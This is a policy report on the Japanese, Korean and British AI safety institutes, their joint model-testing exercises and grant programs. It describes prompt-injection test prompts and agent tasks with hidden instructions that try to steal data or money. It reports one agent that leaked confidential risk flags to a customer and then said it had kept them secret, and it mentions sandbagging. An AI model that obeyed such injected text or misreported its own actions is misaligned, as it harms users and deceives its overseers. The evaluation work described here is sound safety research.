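The developers of a fully open model publish its training data and code as well as its parameters. This lets outside researchers run experiments without a company's approval. A team could take an early LLM-jp model, train one copy with AnswerCarefully and another without, and compare their activations on a dangerous question. That could help show whether safety training has removed the dangerous knowledge or has only trained the model not to share it. If a model repeats a false claim, the team can search the training data for its source.

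Open-weight models from abroad, such as Qwen, allow many of the same experiments, but their developers usually keep the training data private. The Japanese models are therefore most valuable for tracing where a behaviour comes from and for studying problems specific to Japanese.

The main practical limit is compute. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 26 gigabytes of memory, which a single research GPU can provide. NICT has built prototypes of up to 311 billion parameters. A model of that size would need about 622 gigabytes, or eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, just to hold its parameters, and training it would require more.

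Even with enough compute, these experiments can't show what happens inside the strongest closed models. NII found large differences in safety between the open models it tested, so a result from LLM-jp may not apply even to another open model such as Qwen. Closed models are more capable, use unpublished training methods and often run behind extra filters. Researchers can use an open model to develop a hypothesis, for example that refusals weaken during a long conversation, and then test it by sending prompts to a commercial chatbot. They can learn whether the chatbot behaves the same way, but not whether it does so for the same reason. Some behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly on a test, may be rare or absent in weaker models.

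### Agreements with developers and plans for testing

J-AISI has signed memorandums of cooperation with two American developers. The Anthropic agreement, from 29 October 2025, covers sharing information on how companies can evaluate their models' abilities, limits and risks (Japan AISI, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました*, 2025). The OpenAI agreement, from 29 May 2026, also covers cybersecurity and the safety of AI in particular industries (Japan AISI, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました*, 2026). J-AISI's summaries of the agreements don't mention model access or university researchers.

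Anthropic has elsewhere described early access as part of its work with J-AISI, so the institute may receive more than its summary suggests. If so, the arrangement was probably still modest in March 2026, when J-AISI wrote that the British and American institutes were evaluating models with companies and that Japan also needed to explore such cooperation.

The government wants J-AISI to do more testing itself. In December 2025 the cabinet approved a plan for J-AISI to evaluate AI models and quickly double its staff to about 60. J-AISI intends to build an environment for testing other organizations' AI, then use it to study how people could misuse the most advanced models. By July 2026 it had reorganized its six teams into three, one of them for evaluation and research. In June 2026, a draft revision of the government's plan also called for closer work with AI developers, partly because of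 the hacking abilities of models such as Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

J-AISI may have difficulty hiring. In its status report, it blamed a shortage of AI specialists in Japan and abroad, and civil service rules that limit what it can offer people. It also called itself a "virtual organization" whose many members have different rules for handling information, which makes it slow to respond.

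Those different rules could also keep academics from benefiting, because a developer would have to trust the security of every institute and university that had access to its model. Testing everything inside the secretariat would be simpler, but the partners' researchers would still have only the models they can already use.

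## South Korea's institute at ETRI and its consortium

South Korea opened its AI safety institute, called Korea AISI in English, on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, just south of Seoul. It is part of ETRI, a state-funded laboratory under the science ministry. The day it opened, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum to form a consortium centred on the institute. The consortium includes both academics and companies that build AI models, unlike Japan's partnership, which has no companies or universities as members. Being in the same group could help academics get access to those models, but there is no public evidence that it has.

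### Why the government chose ETRI

The government studied the British, American and Japanese institutes before designing its own. On 18 October 2024 it announced that the institute would open inside ETRI the following month, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. It planned to start with ten ETRI employees and some people on loan from other organizations, then add about 20 staff from 2025.

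ETRI probably appealed in large part because it could act quickly. It could lend researchers immediately and already had a hiring system, which the institute still uses. Korea AISI's *AISI Career* refers applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. An independent agency might have had to wait for a new law, and the National Assembly did not pass one covering the institute until a month after it opened.

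The institute has three main sections, according to Korea AISI's *Organization*. One works on policy, national security and relations with other countries' institutes. Another identifies risks and tests models, and the third does basic research. The risks the institute considers include models that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or that could get around human oversight (Korea AISI, *AI Safety Assessment*). The tasks listed for the three sections do not include giving grants to outside researchers.

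### A supporter of companies

The first director, Kim Myung-joo, is a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. At the opening, he said the institute would help Korean AI companies reduce risks that could hurt their global competitiveness and would not be a regulator (*Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*, The Korea Times, 2024). The week before, he had talked with European officials about whether companies that follow Korean AI law could be exempted from some requirements when they enter the European market.

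Two years later, he described a similar aim in an interview with ZDNet Korea (*김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, 2026). He wanted other countries to accept Korean test results so that companies would not have to repeat much the same test in each market. He also said that the institute provides evidence about risks but does not approve or stop a model's release, and that companies and the government decide what to do. Its other services include advice on AI safety (Korea AISI, *AI Safety Policy*).

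Companies may cooperate more readily with an institute that cannot punish them. But the institute needs their goodwill, which may have made it cautious about publishing. It tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, but the list it published in May 2026 gave little more than the models' names and the subjects of the tests. ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026) reported that some in the industry thought the institute had been uneasy about exposing the gap between Korean models and those of the global companies. The institute has also assessed the safety of the science ministry's project to develop Korean models, so a poor result could embarrass its own ministry.

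In June 2026 Kim promised to publish as much as possible from future tests unless the company involved refused. The institute had just released its first detailed report, which covered a joint test with Singapore of whether AI agents leak data. The report replaced the models' names with letters, so academics can learn from the method but can't repeat the test on the same models.

### What the AI Basic Act adds

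The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act combined 19 bills into a single law on promoting and governing AI, according to OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Article 12 authorizes the science minister to run the institute and sets out its work, which includes analysing risks and studying how to evaluate AI (English translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). The article remains in the version of the Act that the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists as promulgated on 20 January 2026.

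The institute therefore has a basis in law, not just in a ministry's plan, but it is still part of ETRI. In September 2026, Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly's science committee, called for an amendment that would give the institute its own budget and control over hiring, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026). He argued that being part of ETRI made it harder for the institute to recruit specialists and to evaluate AI independently.

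The Act has not solved the problem of model access either. It requires foreign AI companies operating in South Korea to appoint a local representative, which gives officials someone to ask for access. But in November 2026, almost ten months after the Act took effect, Kim still named access to models before their release as a problem the institute had to solve.

The debate is about to continue in a new AI Safety Forum, due to launch on 7 December 2026 with a seminar at the National Assembly's library. The subjects are how to improve South Korea's ability to test AI and how the government and companies should respond to risks together (ZDNet Korea, *AI안전포럼 7일 출범*, 2026).

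### Staff, budget and computing power

Critics thought the institute was too small from the day it opened. It had eight people, all on loan from ETRI, while the British institute had about 130, some reportedly paid as much as 200 million won a year. Asia Business Daily reported that the Korean institute planned to have 18 people by January 2025 and eventually about 30. It seems to have reached that target, since about 30 of its researchers attended a workshop with American experts in January 2026, according to Korea AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026).

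Few of these people test models, however. Lee obtained figures from the ministry and the institute showing that the evaluation office had seven staff in September 2026. One worked on laws and norms, which left six to do the technical testing. ZDNet Korea compared the Korean figures with those of three other countries, mostly using data from Lee's office:

| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget |
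|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | Not given | 8.9 billion won |
| United States | 34 | 80 | About 23.2 billion won |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, about 200 in the long term | More than 80 billion won |
| United Kingdom | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | Not given | About 121.6 billion won |

The staff numbers are not fully comparable, because the Korean figure covers one office while the Japanese and British figures seem to cover whole institutes. The American figure is also well below the 60 or so in J-AISI's status report, perhaps because the two sources counted different groups of staff. With about 30 researchers, the Korean institute is roughly as large as J-AISI was before its expansion. The British budget is almost 14 times the Korean one, a gap that is harder to attribute to differences in counting.

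The institute is also short of compute. It uses five GPU servers, two of them rented from a commercial cloud provider. Lee's office said this was not enough to properly test models with trillions of parameters. A rough calculation supports this. At two bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If each server has eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, the institute would need four of its five servers just to hold the model. A compressed version would need less memory, but Kim said testing AI agents was raising the institute's computing costs.

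With so little compute, the institute probably has none to spare for universities. Kim has asked the government to build a test facility cut off from outside networks, so that a model that misbehaves during a test can't damage other systems. The institute would equip it with computers and testing tools. Kim described it as a facility for Korean companies, but academics also need a safe place to test agents, and the government could let them use it too.

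Calls to strengthen Korean testing continued in October, after Microsoft vice chair Brad Smith named the United Kingdom as the country to lead work on international AI safety standards (ZDNet Korea, *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국*, 2026).

### How the consortium works

The consortium's first members included the technology companies Naver and Kakao, the telecommunications company KT, Seoul National University, KAIST (a science and technology university) and Korea University. They agreed to develop and try out safety frameworks together, study policy and international norms, and cooperate on technical work. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reported that the members also described their expertise and what they could contribute. The directors of KAIST's AI research institute and Seoul National University's centre for AI reliability attended the opening.

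A memorandum of this kind is usually not legally binding. There is no public evidence that members pay a fee, receive research money or must do any particular work. J-AISI published its partnership agreement, but the Korean institute does not appear to have published the memorandum, a current list of members, details of any working groups or a budget for the consortium. It is therefore unclear whether all 24 members are still active or how another university laboratory could join.

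Korea AISI's *Collaboration* describes a plan for small, in-depth projects that produce practical results. The institute would use these results in national and international discussions of safety norms. The consortium would also report to the government and give it technical advice, and the government would provide "policy direction guidance". The institute calls the scheme a proposal, so the consortium may work differently in practice.

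Small projects would suit academics, who could contribute to one study without committing a whole laboratory. But if the consortium has no money of its own, professors need a company's support or an existing grant to take part.

### What the members have produced

The consortium's clearest product is a Korean translation of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on the risks of advanced AI written by an international group of experts under Yoshua Bengio. Korea AISI proposed cooperation on a Korean edition in slides that appear to date from spring 2025, and published it on 4 March 2026. According to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026), the institute's own experts prepared the text, and the edition also includes examples of Korean law, policy and technology from consortium members.

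The examples should make the report more useful to Korean companies and officials. But the work took about a year, and the original's 2026 edition came out before the Korean version of the 2025 edition. The institute plans to translate the newer edition too. A translation with added examples is a modest result for a group that set out to develop safety technology together.

Another joint work is a paper on what "AI safety" means, *AI 안전의 개념과 범위*, by Yoo Jae-heung of the Software Policy & Research Institute and two safety institute researchers. They compare the term with others often used in its place, such as reliability, robustness and ethics. They also ask whether it should cover only technical problems or also companies' wider responsibilities, which affects what a safety institute should test. Yoo's organization belongs to the consortium, but the three could easily have written the paper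 without it.

No public evidence shows that a member university has produced a dataset, test or experiment through the consortium. The institute has built Korean-language test questions, which it plans to use with OpenAI to check for false statements and unsafe answers. ZDNet Korea described these as the institute's own work. Universities may well have helped with the questions or with other projects, but no published credits confirm it.

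### The risk map

The institute's best-documented work with an outside research group is a collaboration with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, on the Korean institute's "AI Risk Map". This collaboration is not part of the consortium.

The map sorts risks by their causes, the stage at which they arise and the people or systems responsible. This helps because similar harms can need different precautions. A chatbot might give someone dangerous instructions because its developer trained it badly or because a user got around its safeguards. The developer could fix the training before release, but would have to keep watching for such users afterwards.

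The two organizations began discussing the main parts of the map in July 2025. In November, a Korean delegation visited Washington, presented its progress and proposed joint work on risks to national security. On 1 December, IST wrote that the institute would release the map "soon" (IST, *Putting Research into Policy Action*, 2025).

In late January 2026, about half a year after its first discussions with IST, the institute brought the risk map to a four-day workshop in Pangyo on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The US State Department organized the workshop, and the 11 American participants included people from two national laboratories and the US centre. It is unclear whether the institute has published the complete map, what it changed in response to IST's comments, or whether the joint work on national security has produced anything.

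IST benefited by gaining influence, and its chief trust officer, Steve Kelly, called the project a chance to see IST's work used by an allied government. IST did not report any payment from the Korean institute, and the foundation it thanked for supporting its policy work is American. Sorting risks doesn't require special access to a model, so the project is weak evidence of whether the institute could arrange such access for a partner.

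### Access to the members' models

The consortium's stated aims do not explicitly include giving academics access to companies' models. "Technical cooperation" could include such access, but there is no documented case of a university member receiving a model, a version with reduced safeguards or internal records through the consortium.

The institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, evaluated Kanana, a model from consortium member Kakao. They presented this as the country's first AI safety evaluation. It suggests that member companies will sometimes cooperate with a test, but ZDNet Korea mentioned no university involvement.

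The institute is still trying to get pre-release access to foreign developers' models, so it cannot yet share that access with academic researchers. Kim said in November 2026 that companies do not invite the institute to test a model simply because it wants to. He thought South Korea would have to improve its testing, use diplomacy and change the rules.

Three agreements from 2026 could help. In April, the science ministry signed one with Google DeepMind to discuss safety frameworks and testing methods. The institute signed its own with OpenAI on 17 June. They agreed to share evaluation methods and knowledge of benchmarks, and to exchange technical information for tests that reflect Korean language and society. They left the specific projects and timetable for later talks, according to ZDNet Korea's *"고위험 AI 안전성 강화"…정부, 오픈AI와 협력 확대* (2026). On 18 June, the ministry signed an agreement with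 Anthropic that includes red-teaming AI agents and studying how people might misuse models in Korean. None of the three agreements has a reported role for university researchers.

Some academics may have private arrangements with companies they know through the consortium. The consortium could offer a fairer alternative through the small projects it was designed for. A member company could provide one model for one study, with an open call for applicants.

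### Grants from the science ministry

Korean academics can also get AI research money from the science ministry and its funding agency, the Institute of Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation (IITP). The ministry also oversees the safety institute, so these grants are easy to mistake for the institute's own.

An IITP program for "human-oriented" next-generation AI started with 20 teams and kept only three for its second phase, including one from KAIST, according to KAIST SGVR Lab's *Our Lab Participates in IITP Next-Gen AI Project Meeting at KCC 2026*. KAIST is also in the consortium, but the grant went to a different part of the university from the AI research institute whose director attended the opening. Judging by its title, the program is not specifically about safety, but it is one way for a Korean laboratory to get public money for ambitious AI research without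 going through the safety institute.

The ministry's project to develop Korean models has brought universities closer to a developer. In August 2025, Naver Cloud, part of the Naver group, signed an agreement under that project with KAIST, Seoul National University, Korea University and two others, Asia Business Daily reported in *Naver Cloud Signs Agreement with Five Universities to Foster 'National AI' Talent*. The three named universities were also founding members of the safety consortium. If their researchers have worked closely with Naver's models, this agreement is a more likely explanation than the consortium. But the agreement was meant to train people and support model development, and a company may not welcome partners who look for ways to make its model fail.

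The Korean government could increase its funding for AI safety. Its September 2025 policy agenda includes building a foundation for AI ethics, safety and trust, and assigns the work to the science ministry, according to Korea University's *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (2026). The ministry could fund university research through IITP and have the safety institute suggest the questions. Canada has a similar arrangement, in which applicants to CIFAR's second round had to address the Canadian institute's priorities.

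## Joint model testing by the institutes

The International Network ran three joint testing exercises between October 2024 and July 2025. The South Korean and Singaporean institutes then ran a test of their own, which they reported in full in June 2026. There is no sign of a fourth Network-wide exercise by early December 2026. The main aim each time was to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

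| Exercise | Leaders | Models tested | Test items | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | Automatic |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | One judge model, then people |
| AI agents, July 2025 | Singapore for data leaks and fraud, United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Two unnamed models in each part | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 cybersecurity tasks | Two judge models and people for leaks and fraud; success rates for cybersecurity |
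| Data leaks by agents, June 2026 | South Korea and Singapore | Three unnamed models | 12 tasks | One judge model; people reviewed a 10% sample |

The second and third exercises involved nine of the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States took part only in the first.

### The pilot

The American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, in time for the Network's first meeting. They used public sets of school mathematics problems and reading questions, and the American team also ran a test in 14 languages. The teams knew the mathematics and reading sets were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models, but they mainly wanted to find out whether three institutes would get the same result.

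The institutes' scores on the mathematics problems differed at first, with Singapore's 89.9% more than five percentage points below the highest. The teams shared their code and records and found that the gap arose because their software extracted the model's final answer differently and because they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives Singapore's corrected score as 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

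On the reading questions, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team gave detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's simpler prompts and 73.3 with the British ones. The testers' choices alone can therefore change a score by almost ten points, so academics should be careful about comparing scores from different laboratories.

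### The multilingual exercise, step by step

The American team's language test had found that Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The second exercise tested whether safeguards are also weaker in languages other than English. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the work step by step in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

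The institutes picked two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, to see whether a weakness was specific to one model. They chose a third model, from a different family, as the judge. The results label the tested models A and B without identifying which is which. Vij and colleagues put both at 20 to 30 billion parameters, which fits Gemma 2 but not the downloadable versions of Mistral Large from that period, which had 123 billion. Anyone repeating the test would need to know the exact version.

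**Translating the prompts.** The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 400 came from AILuminate, a public benchmark, and covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property. Another 48 came from AnswerCarefully, the Japanese safety dataset from NII. The other 251 were prompt injections, written to make a model ignore its earlier instructions and, for example, reveal a password.

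The institutes translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, mostly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. Under the guidelines, translators were supposed to leave computer code, ciphers and personal names unchanged, but not every team did. The Telugu prompts, for example, spell names in Telugu script. Small changes in wording could alter a test. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds much more innocent.

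Singapore tried different settings and then ran the tests in all ten languages with Moonshot, an open-source testing tool. It ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run for the analysis. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently.

**Judging the answers.** The judge model labelled each answer as acceptable or not, and as a refusal or not. People at the institutes then made the same two decisions, and theirs counted when they differed from the model's. The annotators could see the model's labels, which may have influenced them, so the reported rates of disagreement may be too low. The Japanese team recommended hiding the labels in future.

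People and the judge disagreed most often in Japanese (up to 18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages the rate was 5% or less.

These averages understate the problem. The Japanese team published a full breakdown for the 400 AILuminate prompts, which produced 800 answers from the two models. People found 111 unacceptable, but the judge accepted 59 of those, or 53%. It never rejected an answer that people accepted. Across the languages, its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

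Human evaluators judged an average of 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's acceptable. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. Prompt injections caused the most problems. In the Japanese team's tests, they succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

### Canada's three languages

The Canadian institute handled Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. It translated only part of the full set: 148 prompts for Cantonese and 248 for Farsi.

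The models often did not answer in the language of the question. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. In the Telugu tests, more than 75% of one model's answers were in English. Some Telugu answers had nothing to do with the question, and the annotator marked many of these as harmless because they contained nothing dangerous. A model may therefore get a high safety score only because it did not understand the question.

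In 21 cases, the English answer was acceptable but the Farsi one was not. One prompt was about what to do if a neighbour was making unlicensed guns. The English answer advised the user to avoid the neighbour and call the authorities, while the Farsi answer suggested talking to the neighbour directly. The judge missed these problems. It also missed many Farsi refusals, because the answers often began with an explanation before refusing.

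The Canadian team found that some prompts did not fit Canadian law. One treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation, but the poem's copyright in Canada expired in 2016. Native speakers who know the local law and culture can catch such errors, but the Telugu and Farsi sections each relied on one annotator, so nobody independently checked the annotator's decisions.

### Testing AI agents

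The Network published its third exercise for a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This time the institutes tested agents, which can use tools such as email, files and web browsers. Seah, Zheng and colleagues report both parts of the exercise in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

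Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group contained a trap, such as a password in a list of tweets to post. The tools were simulated, so mistakes could not hurt anyone.

The agents passed far fewer tests than the chatbots had. The larger, closed model passed an average of 46% of tasks, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23%. An agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or being unable to complete it, so these figures partly measure competence.

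When the user's request was innocent, both agents in the Canadian team's tests did better in Farsi than in English, even if someone had hidden a malicious instruction in the material. The team thought the agents were less able to follow the hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Judging was also harder than before, and the two judge models disagreed with people more often. One disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other, which officially supported only English, on 23% to 41%. This time the organizers kept the models' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, so some of the increase may come from people being less influenced by them.

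The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity part. British, European and Australian teams gave two open-weight models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The teams changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected success. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, removing a tool and rewording the instructions each made almost no difference.

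Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made one model perform worse. The detailed statistics show that this was Model E, but the summary names Model F. The test environment also had faults, such as missing files. A keyword search found signs of these faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

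### The Korean and Singaporean test

The third exercise showed that agents can mishandle private data even when nobody is attacking them. The South Korean and Singaporean institutes followed up by testing agents for data leakage on 12 office and customer-service tasks. They published a first account in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

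Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each of three models, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model simulated the user and judged the results. For each task, the institutes wrote between 5 and 15 factual yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email contained a password. They scored correctness and safety separately, which solved one of the problems with the earlier pass rates.

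The correctness and safety scores could differ sharply. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices. In all of Singapore's runs of this task, two of the models met every correctness criterion but broke at least one safety rule. Reviewers also found an agent that told a customer about confidential risk flags and then reported that it had kept them secret.

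On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's environment but only 35.0% in South Korea's, even though the model, criteria and judge were the same. Academics who test an agent in one environment should therefore expect a different score in another.

The whole Network has since turned to writing guidance. In December 2025 the US centre hosted members in San Diego to discuss automated tests, according to NIST (2026). The resulting guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), was published under the Network's new initials, NAAIMES. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgment on a representative sample. It does not cover tests of safeguards and leaves most problems specific to testing agents to other guides.

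### University researchers and public data

Australia is the clearest case of outside researchers taking part. It drew on the University of New South Wales's AI Institute; Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO; the nonprofit Gradient Institute; and two companies, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists all five for both the multilingual exercise (*Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025) and the agent exercise (*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Neither page explains how the government chose them or mentions an open call.

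Both exercise reports list people without their employers, so other academics may have contributed. The multilingual report lists Satoshi Sekine, who works at both NII and J-AISI. Singapore's institute is part of a university, so some of its staff are academics, though not outside researchers. There is no public evidence that CIFAR grant holders or university members of the Korean consortium took part.

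Outside researchers can reuse much of the work. The multilingual prompts are in Moonshot's public code repository, and the scoring measures are in the tool itself. Testing a new model on all 699 prompts in ten languages would take at most 6,990 exchanges, which would cost about C$140 at two cents each. Finding fluent speakers to read up to 699 answers in every language is harder.

Other researchers can reuse only part of the agent exercise. Most of its tasks came from public benchmarks, and the cybersecurity teams used code that the US centre had published. But the institutes do not appear to have released the translated tasks and tools as a package. Baek and colleagues published the complete criteria for two of their 12 tasks but apparently did not release their test environments.

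### What small institutes gain and what they still cannot test

Joint testing gives a small institute a check on its own work. Singapore might not have found the error in its pilot score without the American and British results. Joint testing also provides expertise that a small institute could not easily hire. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages but needed Canadians to judge the Farsi answers and Kenyans to judge the Kiswahili ones. Kenya also wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise. Sharing the design of 12 complex tasks probably saved South Korea's small team of evaluators a lot of work.

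The institutes appear to have run all of the exercises without special permission from developers. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were available to download, and the closed models in the Korean and Singaporean test were available through APIs. Seah and colleagues do not explain how the institutes accessed the closed model in the agent exercise, but the tests required no more than ordinary paid use.

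The institutes did not test any model before its release or compare a closed model with a version of it that had reduced safeguards. They analysed only what the models wrote and did, although they could also have examined the open-weight models' activations.

The exercises covered crime, privacy, fraud and hacking, but not whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Testing for that risk takes specialist knowledge, and publishing the questions could be dangerous. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute lets evaluators withhold such material under its disclosure guidance, but asks them to be as open as possible about their aims and methods.

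Concealing the models' names is harder to justify on those grounds. It may make the institutes more willing to publish poor results, but users can't tell which product has the weakness, and academics can't check whether its developer has fixed it.

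## British research grants, the Alignment Project and access to models

The United Kingdom's institute helped lead all three of the International Network's joint tests. It also runs larger grant programs than the four smaller institutes, and most of these programs are open to researchers in any country. The Canadian institute helps fund the largest, the Alignment Project, through CIFAR. This is the only one of the British programs that any of the four helps fund.

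### Budget and staff

The UK institute, officially the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The South Korean comparison of national budgets put its funding at about 121.6 billion won, roughly £64 million at 1,900 won to the pound. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years this covers. If spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, an increase of more than 60%.

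The AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, according to *The Alignment Project*. With that many, it can assign a researcher to advise each team it funds, which would be difficult for any of the smaller institutes.

### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The project funds research on how to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions and how to stop a system that does.

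In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million in funding, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

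The £27 million is a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had funded about US$12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the launch. At US$1.34 to the pound, £27 million is about three times that amount.

The money comes from 16 organizations:

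| Type of funder | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Public bodies and research organizations | The UK, Canadian and Australian institutes; CIFAR; UK Research and Innovation; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency |
| Technology companies | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Philanthropic and investment funds | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, Safe AI Fund, Schmidt Sciences, Sympatico Ventures |

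OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the total. The institute does not appear to have published a full breakdown, so the British taxpayers' contribution is unclear.

The companies have a conflict of interest because they are paying for research into the weaknesses of products they sell. A joint fund led by a government gives researchers more independence from a developer than a grant from that developer alone. But the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so a company could decline to support a project that might embarrass it. There is no public evidence that any company has done so.

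### How the institute chose the projects

Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply, subject to financial and legal checks. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organization for the length of the grant, so most PhD students could not lead a project, but they could join a team and be paid from the grant. The institute invited independent researchers to apply and planned to pair them with a host. Companies could receive investment in return for a stake.

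Applicants first sent in a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and 200 on the budget. The institute's staff judged these forms on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass all five criteria. In CIFAR's second Catalyst round, by contrast, reviewers added up weighted scores, so a strong mark on one criterion could make up for a weak one on another.

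Each shortlisted team then worked for three or four weeks with a "research sponsor" from the institute, who helped the team improve its methods, plan and budget. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, so the sponsors could not vote for teams they had coached. A selection board made the final decisions, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

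The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Fewer than 8% of all applicants succeeded, compared with almost 60% of those shortlisted, because the institute rejected most applications on the short form. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first results. If the institute kept to it, its staff judged more than 100 applications a day. Applicants rejected at this stage received no individual feedback.

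### The terms of a grant

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects in cash, the average would be £450,000. The true average may be lower, because the total might include donated computing.

The grants cover all eligible costs, including salaries, software, datasets, compute and some overheads. The institute recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funds directly and 6 to 24 months for the program in general. A university may need six months just to hire a postdoctoral researcher. Applicants pointed this out, and the institute let them build recruitment time into their plans.

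The Alignment Project normally pays each month for work already done, once the team has reported on its milestones. A small nonprofit may struggle to cover a few months of salaries in the meantime, though a large university can do so easily. The researchers own what they create, and the Alignment Project receives a free licence to use it.

The publication rules are too vague for a program of this kind. The institute told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the project, and advised them to clarify the requirements before releasing results. CIFAR, by contrast, generally expects the researchers in its program to make their results open. A researcher funded by an AI developer would be wise to get a written guarantee of the right to publish before starting.

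### The first projects

The institute chose three projects to illustrate the range. One is from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that the Canadian government also supports. LawZero is building a model that proposes explanations and a second component that checks them. The two exchange information in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also wants the system to track how trustworthy its sources are and to separate fact from opinion.

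Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero and sits on the advisory board that guides the Alignment Project's research focus. The institute had said it would take conflicts of interest into account when reviewing applications, but its announcement did not explain how it had handled this one. A similar problem arose with CIFAR's council.

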